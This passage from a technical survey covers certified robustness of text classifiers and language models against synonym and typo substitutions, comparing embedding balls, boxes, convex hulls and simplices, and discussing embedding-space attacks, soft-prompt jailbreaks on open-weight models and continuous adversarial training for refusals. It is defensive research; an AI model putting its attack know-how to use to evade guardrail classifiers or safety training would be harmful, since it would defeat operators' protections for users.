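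*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023; not the Zhang behind the GPT-2 certificates) uses a majority vote over noisy inputs, as Ye and colleagues did, but shapes the noise using the word vectors. For synonym swaps, the noise makes close synonyms more likely than distant ones. For inserted words, the method adds Gaussian noise directly to the vectors.

A standard theorem turns Gaussian noise into a certified ball. If the noise has strength σ, the winning label has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the vote stays the same for every change to the vectors with an ℓ2 length of up to

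R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In the toy language with σ = 1, the vote for "good" is 76% positive and 24% negative. This gives ½ × (0.707 + 0.707) = 0.707, exactly the radius without noise, which still falls short of "fine". No other choice of σ changes the result, because the score is linear.

The theorem is about vectors. Zhang, Hong and colleagues call a radius "practical" if it corresponds to a number of changed words, and they claim this for swaps, reordering, insertions and deletions, so their final guarantee is meant to be about words. For an ℓ2 radius, the conversion to words depends on how far apart the vectors are. Zhang, Hong and colleagues also vary the strength of the Gaussian noise by direction, because noise of equal strength in every direction can distort the embedding space.

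Zhang, Hong and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across three text collections and two kinds of network, 64% better than earlier methods. This average combines several types of attack, so it doesn't show how often a certificate covers a whole synonym list. They also object that earlier methods unrealistically treat all synonyms as equally likely. But an attacker doesn't choose synonyms at random, and a certificate must hold for even the least likely one. The shape of the noise matters because it affects how many correct predictions the defender can certify, not because it needs to imitate an attacker.

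### Moving the synonyms closer

A defender who controls the embedding can also reduce the covering radius. The fourfold squeeze along (1, 1) did this in the toy language, after which the certified ball around "good" covers the whole list and still excludes "bad".

Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, achieve something similar by training. They first train the word table alone on pairs of words, and minimise the following loss, where d is the distance between the two vectors:

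related pair: α × d
unrelated pair: m − d if d is less than m, otherwise 0

This pulls related words together and pushes unrelated words at least m apart. They then freeze the embedding table and train a transformer on top of it. For each test sentence, they search for the largest ℓ∞ radius at which a zonotope verifier can prove that the answer holds when every word's vector moves within that radius. The sentence passes if this radius is at least the covering radius.

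Two of the networks predict from census records, rewritten as sentences, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The certificate is meant to show that swapping gender terms doesn't affect the prediction. A third network detects toxic comments. The tests used 50 sentences per task:

| Task | Transformer blocks | Accuracy | Sentences certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 8 | 88% | 90% |
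| Salary | 10 | 88% | 12% |
| Toxic comments | 3 | 95% | 50% |

The fall from 90% to 12% may mean that the network is less robust, or only that the bounds are looser because the network is deeper. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and count the sentences as uncertified either way.

Because they compare the two radii, their guarantee applies to words, unlike those in most work on embedding balls. The weakness is their choice of words. They took the 50 nearest neighbours of "male" and "female" in the trained table and treated them as equivalent. If training failed to pull some gender term close enough, that term is missing from the list and cannot lower the score. A fairer test would have used a list fixed in advance, such as the gendered word pairs used for training.

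Another danger comes from the neighbours of toxic terms, which include "monkey" and fragments such as "er". The table also places "gay" close to an insult. If a comment's certified label is "toxic", the guarantee may extend that label to a harmless comment that uses one of these words instead. In that case, the ball contains words that should change the label, because training moved them there.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that a certificate would cover deliberate misspellings of an insult. This is true only if the misspelling is a single token whose vector lies inside the ball, but a tokenizer usually splits an unfamiliar spelling into several tokens.

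The method suits gender terms because a fair salary prediction shouldn't distinguish between them. The furthest neighbour was 0.0003 away, so the network receives almost the same vector for all these terms. Doing this for every synonym in the language would be a problem because Jia and colleagues found chains of neighbours linking "good" to "terrible".

### Testing only the words inside the ball

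A defender who only wants a guarantee about words can also avoid proving anything about other vectors. The discrete ball at position i contains only the words within distance ε:

D(x, i, ε) = { w in the vocabulary : ‖e(w) − e(xᵢ)‖ ≤ ε }

The classifier passes if it gives the same label with each of these words at position i, which is local discrete robustness for a single position. We can find the largest safe radius by sorting the vocabulary by distance from the original word and running the classifier on each word in turn until the label changes. For "good", the label first changes at "bad", so the classifier passes at every radius below 1.131, compared with 0.707 for the continuous ball.

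The difference can be much larger for real networks. In Shi and colleagues' experiments on three-layer transformers, the nearest label-changing word was 15 times as far away as the average certified radius. Checking words also works for any classifier, with the same numerical rounding as in normal use. Every failure is a readable text, and no classifier fails because of a vector that matches no word.

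With several positions, the number of texts to check depends on how the ball limits the changes. Suppose a text consists of "good" repeated 20 times, and "decent" is the only other word in range. If each position has its own ball, there are 2²⁰ texts to check, or about a million. If a single ℓ2 ball of radius 1 limits the total change, each swap adds 0.18 to the squared distance, so at most five swaps fit and 21,700 texts remain. A joint ball works like a swap budget in which swaps to closer words use up less of the budget.

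Longer texts with more alternatives soon have too many combinations to check one by one. But if the score is a sum of separate contributions from each position, the worst text has the worst word in every position. With 20 positions and ten words for each, finding it takes 200 evaluations instead of 10²⁰. For other networks, the defender has to use a method such as randomized smoothing, or return to a continuous region that contains the words.

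The discrete test shows almost nothing about the vectors between words. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that a finite search comes close to the continuous worst case if its candidates leave no large gaps, but the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A vocabulary has far too few words. Even if a vocabulary of 50,000 words were arranged in the best possible way inside one 300-dimensional ball, some vector in the ball would be at least 96% of the radius away from every word.

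The guarantee also does not cover words added later. If the toy vocabulary gains "dreadful" at (−0.6, 0.6), which scores −0.2, the discrete ball of radius 1 around "good" no longer passes. A proof for the continuous ball of radius 0.707 remains valid whatever words are added. In practice this advantage is small, because developers usually retrain a classifier when they change its vocabulary, and retraining invalidates both guarantees. If they add words to the table without retraining, checking a new word at one position takes a single run of the classifier.

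For whole sentences, the discrete ball is easy to define but impossible to check completely. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari define it as every text whose Sentence-BERT vector is within a chosen distance of the original's, and search it by generating paraphrases. They found a label change for about 11% of the sentences with four paraphrases per sentence, 31% with 25, and 39% with all the paraphrases generated. The share was still rising when the paraphrases ran out, so passing such a search shows only that a sentence is robust to the paraphrases tried.

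For words, a discrete ball is a substitution set whose lists come from a distance rule, like those of Ye and colleagues. Their cosine threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a radius of 0.632 for vectors of length 1. The discrete test therefore doesn't solve the problem of opposites. At radius 1.414, the ball around "good" still contains "bad", so a correct classifier fails the test. To certify "fine" and "great", the defender has to remove "bad" from the list by hand or choose a region with a different shape.

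## Enclosing a set of swaps in a box, hull or simplex

A ball around the embedding of "good" extends as far towards "bad" as towards "fine". A list of allowed swaps for each word can exclude "bad", but the swaps in a typical film review combine into 10³¹ allowed texts, too many to check one by one. A defender can instead enclose each word's listed swaps in a continuous region whose shape depends on their embeddings.

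### A box around each list

Jia and colleagues use the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the listed words. If e(w) is the vector of the word w, the limits for position i and coordinate j are

lower limit = the smallest e(w)ⱼ over all words w in S(x, i)
upper limit = the largest e(w)ⱼ over all words w in S(x, i)

The box for the list "good", "fine" and "great" runs from −1 to 1 in both coordinates. A longer text has one box per position, and together these boxes contain every combination of listed swaps. One run of interval bound propagation (IBP) can therefore certify all 10³¹ texts.

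The box always fits inside the ℓ∞ cube that reaches every synonym, since no coordinate of a listed word differs from the original by more than the covering radius. It is usually much smaller, because the cube has the same width in every coordinate. In the toy language the two coincide, so the proof fails for the box too. The score s(v) = v₁ − v₂ + 1 is 1 at all three words but −1 at the corner (−1, 1), and the box also contains "bad".

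With real word vectors, nearly all the corners match no word. A box in 300 dimensions has 2³⁰⁰ corners, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the list has at most nine words. A corner matches a word only if that word has an extreme value in all 300 coordinates.

### The convex hull

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, propose three criteria for a region that represents word swaps:

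1. Inclusiveness: it contains every allowed substitute.
2. Exclusiveness: it is otherwise as small as possible.
3. Optimisation: it is continuous and convex, so that gradient methods can search it.

*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* argues that the convex hull of the listed words is the best choice because it is the smallest convex region that contains them all. In comparison, ℓ2 balls can miss substitutes, and boxes are larger than necessary.

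The three toy words lie on a straight line, so their hull is the segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), which excludes "bad". The two coordinates are equal everywhere on the segment, so s is always 1 and the hull passes the check that the box failed.

Under a linear score such as s, certifying a hull only requires checking the words, as with the guardrail classifiers. Neural networks are not linear, however. A small ReLU network can compute a second score, t(v) = |v₁ + v₂ − 1| − 0.5, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). This score is 0.5 for "good" and "fine" and 2.5 for "great", so all three words pass. But it is −0.5 at (0.5, 0.5), halfway between "good" and "fine", so the hull fails. Any other convex region containing those two words would also fail, because it would contain the same midpoint.

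Finding the faces of a hull takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, so Casadio and colleagues used boxes for their sentence vectors. Dong and colleagues avoid finding the faces by writing each point of the hull as a weighted average of the listed vectors, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. They then adjust the weights by gradient search.

They use this search for adversarial training. For each training text, the program looks for the weights that do the most damage and trains the classifier on the resulting vectors. This produces no certificate, because a gradient search can miss the worst point. On IMDB, a convolutional network trained this way classified 78.2% of reviews correctly under the genetic attack, a search that combines and mutates swaps. That figure could fall under a better attack. A network trained on boxes classified 75.0% correctly, but Jia and colleagues report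 that it also has a certificate for 74.2% of reviews.

Dong and colleagues also measured whether the points between words matter in training. They added a penalty for spreading the weights over several words, which pushes the search towards vectors of real words. For the convolutional network on IMDB, the results were:

| Strength of the penalty | Unaltered reviews | Genetic attack | PWWS attack |
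|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6% | 75.1% | 61.6% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 76.8% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 78.2% | 75.7% |
| 15 | 81.2% | 76.1% | 78.3% |

PWWS replaces words one at a time, starting with those that most affect the classifier's output. Without the penalty, part of the training went toward resisting vectors that no attacker can submit. A moderate penalty improved all three figures, including accuracy on unaltered reviews.

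### Extra points and loose bounds

A proof over a box or hull can fail for two reasons even when the classifier is robust on the list. One is an extra point, a vector in the region that matches no allowed text but gets a different answer. Under the score t, (0.5, 0.5) is such a point. A complete verifier must reject the hull because the answer changes at that point.

A proof can also fail because the verifier's bound is loose. Suppose a network computes h₁ = ReLU(v₁ + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(v₂ + 1) in its first layer and outputs h₁ − h₂ + 1. On the hull of the three toy words, h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so the output is always 1. IBP bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, each by [0, 2], which gives an output range of [−1, 3]. The proof fails even though every point in the hull gets the same answer.

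A complete verifier would remove the loose bounds but not the extra points, and it would require a lot of computation. Choosing a smaller region can both tighten the bounds and exclude some of the extra points.

As with any relaxation, both kinds of error can only make the classifier look less robust than it is. A certificate is always valid for the enclosed texts, but certification may fail even when no allowed text changes the classifier's answer. After a failure, the defender can search for an allowed text that does change it. Finding one proves that the classifier is not robust to these swaps, but an unsuccessful search is conclusive only if it covers the whole list.

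Whether an alarm is false also depends on the list. If the toy vocabulary includes "decent" at (0.3, 0.3), t gives it −0.1. The hull's failure is a false alarm for the list "good", "fine" and "great", but it points to a real weakness if the attacker may also use "decent".

### Stretching a simplex to fit a swap budget

If the attacker has a swap budget δ, a box is needlessly large because it still contains texts in which every word has changed. Huang and colleagues therefore used a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to any number of dimensions, in their 2019 study of typos and synonyms.

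Let x₀ be the vector of the whole original text, formed by joining its word vectors end to end, and let p₁ to p_M be the vectors of all texts with exactly one swap. With a budget of one, the region is the convex hull of these M + 1 points. With a larger budget, the number of allowed texts grows exponentially, and so does the work of listing them. Huang and colleagues instead keep the same number of corners and move each one δ times as far from the original:

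z_m = x₀ + δ(p_m − x₀)

The stretched region contains every text with up to δ swaps. To see why, take a text x with k swaps, and number the single swaps so that these are the first k. Swaps at different positions change different coordinates, so their effects add up:

x = x₀ + (p₁ − x₀) + … + (p_k − x₀)

Each difference p_m − x₀ equals (z_m − x₀)/δ. Substituting this gives

x = (1 − k/δ)x₀ + (1/δ)z₁ + … + (1/δ)z_k

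The weights sum to 1, and none is negative as long as k is at most δ. The text is therefore a weighted average of the corners and lies in their hull.

For example, let the text be "good good", with "fine" and "great" as the listed substitutes and δ = 2. Nine texts are allowed, but there are only five corners. One corner moves the first word to (2, 2) and leaves the second at (0, 0), and another moves the second word to (2, 2) and leaves the first at (0, 0). The text "fine fine" has both words at (1, 1), halfway between these two corners.

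No word in the language has the vector (2, 2), which is twice as far from "good" as "fine" is. In general, each corner lies δ times as far from the original word as the synonym it comes from. With a budget of δ = 6, the verifier has to cover vectors six times as far from the original word as its synonyms are.

For a linear score, we can calculate exactly what this costs. The lowest score over the simplex is the original score minus δ times the largest drop from any single swap. The true worst case subtracts the δ largest drops at different positions. Suppose a five-word text has a score of 1, and that the worst swaps at the five positions lower it by 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. With a budget of three, the lowest scores are:

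| Region | Calculation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| All texts with up to three swaps | 1 − (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2) | 0.2 |
| Stretched simplex | 1 − 3 × 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Separate hulls with no budget | 1 − (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2) | −0.1 |

The classifier is robust to every allowed text, but neither region can prove it.

The simplex is most useful for a unit that reads many words. A unit in the first layer of a convolutional network may read only three neighbouring words, so at most three swaps can affect it. With a budget of three or more swaps, the stretched simplex never gives tighter limits for that unit than separate hulls at the three positions.

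### Counting the swaps instead

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, enforce the budget without stretching any enclosing shape. Their verifier computes a lower bound on the classifier's margin that is linear in the word vectors and holds for every allowed text. It then finds the minimum of this bound over the texts themselves using dynamic programming, which builds the answer up from smaller cases.

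Let g(i, j) be the lowest score after considering the first i words and swapping exactly j of them, with the remaining words unchanged. At each word, the attacker either leaves it alone or uses one swap:

g(i, j) = the smaller of g(i − 1, j) and g(i − 1, j − 1) − (largest drop at word i)

In the five-word example, this gives:

| Word | Largest drop | No swaps | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 3 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
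| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | – |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The lowest value in the last row, 0.2, is the true worst case. Sorting the drops and subtracting the three largest gives the same answer. The amount of computation grows with the number of words and the size of the budget, not with the number of texts.

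This last step is exact, but the linear function may still be loose. The verifier needs bounds on the units inside the network to construct it. In the fastest version, these bounds come from IBP, which does not use the budget, so the budget affects only the final calculation.

Xu and colleagues tested an ordinary transformer on SST-2, allowing up to six synonym swaps per sentence. It classified 82.0% of unaltered sentences correctly. Their best linear bounds certified 65.0% of sentences for one swap, 44.5% for three and 38.7% for six, while IBP certified 0.6% at every budget. So when the attacker may change only one word, at least 64.4% of the test sentences were robust but IBP failed to certify them. These failures come partly from ignoring the budget and partly from loose bounds. The same linear bounds certified no sentences for an ordinary LSTM.

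Training against the bounds almost eliminated the budget's effect on certified accuracy. A transformer trained for six swaps classified 78.5% of unaltered sentences correctly, and the linear bounds certified 77.4% at every budget from one to six swaps. IBP alone certified 76.6% on a transformer trained against IBP's bounds. The method of counting swaps matters most when the defender wants to certify a classifier without retraining it.

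### Checking the bounds against every text

Huang and colleagues kept their substitution sets small enough to check every text, so their study shows true robustness and not only bounds on it. They used two collections, SST and AG News. For synonyms they took word pairs from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and required the same part of speech. For typos they allowed one neighbouring key per letter. The largest numbers of variants for a single test text were:

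| Swaps allowed | SST, synonyms | SST, typos | AG News, typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 206 | 722 |
| 2 | 674 | 21,116 | 260,282 |
| 3 | 5,136 | 1,436,026 | too many to check |

They trained small convolutional networks in four ways. Each cell below gives three accuracies: on unaltered texts, under the HotFlip attack, and when a text counts as correct only if every variant gets the right label. The last two allow up to three swaps per text for SST and two for AG News.

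| Training | SST, synonyms | SST, typos | AG News, typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 / 71.3 / 69.8 | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3 | 89.5 / 75.4 / 65.1 |
| With random variants | 85.4 / 72.7 / 71.6 | 79.8 / 37.8 / 13.7 | 88.4 / 77.5 / 72.0 |
| With successful attacks | 85.0 / 76.8 / 74.6 | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8 | 90.5 / 85.5 / 81.6 |
| Against IBP bounds | 81.7 / 77.2 / 76.5 | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1 | 87.6 / 87.1 / 87.1 |

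The benefit of training against the bounds depends on how many variants there are. For typos on SST, this training raised accuracy under an exhaustive check of the variants from 10.3% to 73.1%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences from 79.8% to 74.2%. Training on successful attacks reached only 25.8% on the exhaustive check. For synonyms, training against the bounds scored only 1.9 points higher on that check than training on attacks, and 3.3 points lower on unaltered text.

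When each sentence has at most 5,136 synonym variants, running a small classifier on all of them is quick and gives an exact answer, so certification doesn't need a simplex. A continuous region is more useful in training, which requires estimating the worst case for every sentence repeatedly. It also becomes necessary for longer texts and larger budgets. The IBP check takes the same amount of computation whatever the budget.

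On the network trained against IBP bounds, IBP certified about as many sentences as the exhaustive check, so it rarely failed to certify a robust sentence. On networks trained in other ways, the bounds were too loose to certify most sentences. The method uses the simplex only in the first layer, where it runs every corner through the layer and records each unit's lowest and highest values. Later layers use ordinary intervals, which become looser with depth. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only shallow networks.

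### How many failures are false alarms?

Film reviews have too many variants to check exhaustively, but the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy puts an upper bound on the number of false alarms, because the true robust accuracy lies between the two. Jia and colleagues report both measurements for IMDB and for SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, the attacker may change only the second sentence.

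| Task and network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, convolutional | with random swaps | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, convolutional | against the boxes | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | against the boxes | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, attention | with random swaps | 70.8% | 1.4% |
| SNLI, attention | against the boxes | 73.7% | 72.4% |

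For the SNLI network trained with random swaps, the true figure could be anywhere between 1.4% and 70.8%, so the box gives the defender almost no information. Training against the boxes narrows this range to 1.3 points. The precision of the same verifier therefore depends heavily on how the network was trained.

Training against the boxes lowers accuracy on unaltered text, because the classifier must also give the right answer at points that match no text. On IMDB, the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. Its accuracy on its training reviews was only 86%, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help.

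They also had to introduce the boxes gradually, starting training with each box shrunk to the original word's vector and then letting it grow to full size. Using full-size boxes from the beginning lowered certified accuracy by five points. Once the network was trained, certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

### Where later layers lose precision

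The LSTM may score lower because it updates an internal state once per word, and errors can build up over hundreds of words. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, study this build-up using the same kind of synonym boxes. They separate the precision lost within a single update from the precision lost in passing a box from one update to the next.

Their simplest example has a state of two numbers. Each update rotates the state by 45 degrees, shrinks it to 85% of its length and adds an input between −ε and ε. The true state never gets further than 4.7ε from zero. But at every step IBP has to enclose the rotated box in a larger one with sides parallel to the axes, which enlarges the box more than the shrinking reduces it. After 20 updates, IBP's bounds on each number are about ±93ε, and they keep growing without limit.

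Not every network that reads text in sequence has this problem. Mamba, a more recent design, multiplies each number in its state by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds an input, without mixing the numbers. Given the limits on those factors and inputs, carrying the boxes from one update to the next makes them no looser. Xie and Alanwar found that IBP was still quite loose for Mamba, but the looseness came from computing the limits within each update. In their trained LSTM-type networks, the boxes became uninformative after a few dozen tokens.

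Attention layers also lose precision when each attention weight is bounded separately, because separate bounds ignore that the weights sum to 1. Suppose the attention scores of two positions each range from −1 to 1. Each attention weight then ranges from 0.12 to 0.88. If both positions have the value 1, the weighted average is always 1, but adding the separate bounds gives a range from 0.24 to 1.76.

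*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact range of the weighted average instead. The average is lowest when the positions with the lowest values have the highest scores allowed and the others have the lowest. Only the cut-off between the two groups is unknown, so for K positions it is enough to sort them by value and try K + 1 cut-offs.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested this on images. For a small network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the share of correctly classified images that received a certificate rose from 20.3% to 77.8% at one radius. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. They also prove that no method can get tighter limits from the score intervals alone. Any further improvement must use information that separate intervals discard, such as how scores move together or how scores and values depend on the same inputs.

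According to Ataei, interval bounds for attention overestimate the output's movement by a fixed fraction, however small the box is. Smaller boxes still help, because even a large relative error doesn't prevent certification when the movement is small compared with the classifier's margin.

### Choosing word vectors that fit in a box

A box fits poorly around "good", "fine" and "great" only because they lie along a diagonal. Suppose a layer first replaces each vector (v₁, v₂) with (a, b), where a = v₁ + v₂ and b = v₁ − v₂. The three words move to (0, 0), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and "bad" moves to (0, −1.6). The box around the three words is now a line segment, which excludes "bad". The score s equals b + 1, which is 1 everywhere on the segment, so IBP succeeds.

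The verifier must apply the layer before drawing the box. If it draws the box around the original vectors and then applies the layer, b ranges from −2 to 2 and the proof fails as before.

Jia and colleagues add such a layer to their classifiers and learn its weights during training. The layer processes each word separately, so the program can apply it to every listed word before drawing the box. With the box drawn after the layer, a convolutional network reached a certified accuracy of 74.2% on the test data. They could not train one to a certified accuracy above 52.2% on their development data when they left out the layer or drew the box before it.

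Better word vectors can make a classifier easier to certify, even without special training. Huang and colleagues suspected that their bounds were loose because synonyms were far apart in the standard GloVe vectors, so they repeated the synonym experiment with counter-fitted vectors. For an ordinary network and one swap, the number of sentences that IBP could certify increased by up to 33.2%. Accuracy under the exhaustive check also improved, so the classifier itself became more robust. Accuracy on unaltered text fell slightly.

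In *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) train the word vectors directly to make the boxes small. For each word and each coordinate, they take the largest difference between the word and any of its synonyms, and minimise the sum of these differences. A second term pushes randomly chosen other words away until they are a set distance from the word. Without it, training could shrink the boxes by drawing the whole vocabulary together. Chen and colleagues later used a similar method to cover gender terms with balls.

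The certified accuracies for a convolutional network were:

| Training | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the boxes | 76.73% | 88.72% | 69.15% |
| New vectors, then ordinary training | 72.37% | 89.51% | 66.86% |
| New vectors and training against the boxes | 84.78% | 93.66% | 76.95% |

The network in the middle row had only one round of ordinary training after the vectors were fixed, so nearly all its certifiability came from the vectors. More ordinary training made it less certifiable, presumably because nothing kept the later layers from amplifying the small differences that remained.

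How the program measures the size of a box also matters. Minimising the sum of the differences across all coordinates gave 84.78% on IMDB, while minimising only the largest difference gave 60.60%. A unit in the next layer sums contributions from every coordinate, so narrowing one side of the box leaves most of the uncertainty.

A smaller box might also protect against synonyms that the defender missed. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained on a random part of each word's list and certified against the full list. As the known part shrank, certified accuracy fell quickly with ordinary boxes but stayed fairly stable with the new vectors and ordinary training. However, the missing words came from the same lists, so they were near neighbours of the known ones. The test does not show what happens with synonyms that the list-building method would never find. Wang and colleagues did not apply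 their method to BERT, because interval bounds on attention layers are too loose.

If the list wrongly treats two words with different meanings as synonyms, training moves their vectors closer together and makes it harder for the classifier to tell them apart. The damage seems small on IMDB, where a certified accuracy of 84.78% means the classifier labels at least that share of unaltered reviews correctly.

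In the extreme case, merging neighbouring words shrinks each box to a single point. Jia and colleagues rejected this approach, but Dong and colleagues tested it on IMDB, and the classifier got 71.3% of reviews right. No listed swap can change the classifier's input, so its accuracy is guaranteed to stay at 71.3% under any attack using those swaps, without a verifier. This is higher than the 63.0% that Jia and colleagues certified for an LSTM, and 2.9 points below the result for their best convolutional network.

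## Attackers who submit words and attackers who submit vectors

Merging neighbouring words restricts only attackers whose text goes through the table of word vectors. An attacker who can feed vectors directly into the next layer can choose any vector, including one that no word has. Whether a substitution set or an embedding-space ball is the better threat model therefore depends partly on what the attacker can submit.

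### What arrives through a text box

Most people use a classifier or chatbot through a web page or programming interface that accepts text. The operator's software looks up the vectors, so an attacker can only reach vectors in the table. In the original four-word language, the vector for "good" is the only one in its certified ℓ2 ball that an attacker can reach through a text box. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, explain that most threat models leave out vector attacks because they focus on attacks that also work on closed models, whose interfaces usually require natural language.

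An attacker who finds a damaging vector on a private copy of the model could try submitting the nearest word. In the toy language, the vector (−1.5, −0.4) scores −0.1, but the nearest word, "great", scores 1, so the attack fails. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, found that adversarial vectors for large language models also usually stop working when rounded to the nearest real tokens. Text attacks remain possible because attackers can search among tokens directly.

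An embedding-space ball contains vectors that users of a text box cannot submit, and it leaves out words they can type, such as "bad". *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the limits of certification, points out that a certificate over a ball guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same only if the attacker stays inside the ball.

No interface forces attackers to use listed synonyms either, but a list can describe what an attacker wants. Someone trying to get an insult past a filter still wants the victim to feel insulted, so the new wording has to keep the meaning. The distance between two vectors measures a change in meaning only as well as the embedding reflects meaning.

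### People who run the model themselves

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer, and supply vectors directly, skipping the embedding table. Schwinn and colleagues noted that this works on any open model and judged such attacks considerably more powerful than attacks through text. A few months later, *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), by the same group, found that surveys of threats to language models still largely ignored them.

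Some attackers do submit vectors, but a small ball doesn't describe what they can do. In image work, the radius represents how much change a person would notice. Nobody inspects the vectors inside a private copy, so the attacker can move as far from the original as they like. If every vector is allowed, a classifier is robust only if it always gives the same answer. For "good", an attacker needs to move only slightly more than 0.707 and faces no penalty for moving further.

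This attacker also controls everything else, so if the model is a guardrail classifier, they can change its threshold or delete it. A certificate for a guardrail is useful to an operator who runs the model for other people, who usually submit text. With open weights, anyone can also compute the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues warn that this helps attackers, because they can avoid searching inside that radius.

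When the target is a chatbot, there may be no original meaning to preserve. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, contrast classifiers, which should keep their label when the input changes slightly, with chatbots, which should not produce harmful content whatever the prompt. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, therefore doesn't have to resemble any earlier prompt. When Hu and colleagues trained on vectors, they set the radius to infinity and limited the search only by its number of steps, which also left one fewer setting to tune.

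A small ball does fit one kind of change that involves no attacker, the rounding from storing the embedding table at lower precision. This moves each coordinate by at most half a rounding step, so an input's vectors stay within a small ℓ∞ ball around their original values. A certificate for that ball guarantees that the rounding won't change the classifier's answer.

### Images and sound

Many language models also accept images or audio, which an encoder turns into vectors that enter the model alongside the vectors for text. These inputs can reach many more points in embedding space than words can. *Soft Prompt Threats* cites earlier work in which the image-processing part of such a model was easier to attack than the language part.

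Suppose the toy classifier also accepts pictures of two grey pixels, with values a and b from 0 to 255, and that the encoder turns each picture into the vector (2a/255 − 1, 2b/255 − 1). The 65,536 possible pictures are then spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1 on each axis. About 25,500 of them fall inside the certified ball around "good", so the proof that covers only one typed input also covers all of those pictures.

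The ball still doesn't describe an attacker who uploads their own picture, since 8,256 of the pictures have a negative score and the attacker can choose one of them. A small region makes sense when an altered picture has to pass for the original, such as when an attacker changes a product photo that both shoppers and a shop's AI assistant will see. The limit then applies to the pixels, because people see those.

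If each pixel in the toy example may change by up to eight steps, each coordinate of the vector changes by up to 0.063, so the reachable vectors fit in a cube of that radius. With a real encoder, some small pixel changes may move the output a long way and others hardly at all. A proof that starts from the pixels has to include the encoder, while one that starts from the encoder's output needs a region large enough to contain every vector the allowed pixel changes can produce, which is the covering problem again.

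### Moving word vectors to improve a classifier

Training a network on altered vectors might also make it harder to fool with text. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, were among the first to train text classifiers this way. For each training text, they join the word vectors end to end and compute the gradient g of the log-probability of the correct label. They then add the change

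r = −ε g / ‖g‖₂

which has length ε and points in the direction that lowers this probability fastest. The network learns to give the correct label both with and without the change.

They proposed this only as regularisation, a way to stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely and so improve its accuracy on new text. The changed vectors match no word, and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer, so they wrote that the method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary". On IMDB, a version of the method that can also learn from unlabelled reviews reduced the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%.

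Random changes to the vectors helped less. A random change to a vector of 256 numbers typically has only about one sixteenth of its length along the gradient, so most of it has little effect on the answer.

A change of length ε matters less when word vectors are longer, which is also why certified radii depend on scale. To stop the network from reducing the effect of the change by learning very long vectors, Miyato and colleagues normalised the embeddings. They shifted and rescaled each coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the vocabulary, weighting words by frequency.

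The training also affected which words were close together. With ordinary training or random changes, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good". Miyato and colleagues report that adversarial training improved the word vectors. If adversarial training moves opposites apart, a ball around "good" can grow larger before it reaches "bad".

### Continuous adversarial training

In 2024, researchers applied the idea to chatbots, this time as a defence. Earlier methods trained language models on text attacks, but finding a strong text attack for every training example was slow. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, search among vectors instead. Each training step works as follows:

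1. Take a harmful request, a harmful answer to it and a fixed refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that."
2. Look up the request's token vectors and place an ℓ2 ball around each. The radius is 5% to 10% of the average length of a token vector, depending on the model.
3. Search these balls for ten steps, looking for changes δ that make the harmful answer more likely.
4. Adjust the model so that, given the changed vectors, the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
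5. Train on ordinary conversations too, since otherwise the model may learn to refuse everything.

Leaving out some technical limits, the quantity to minimise is

−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary prompt)

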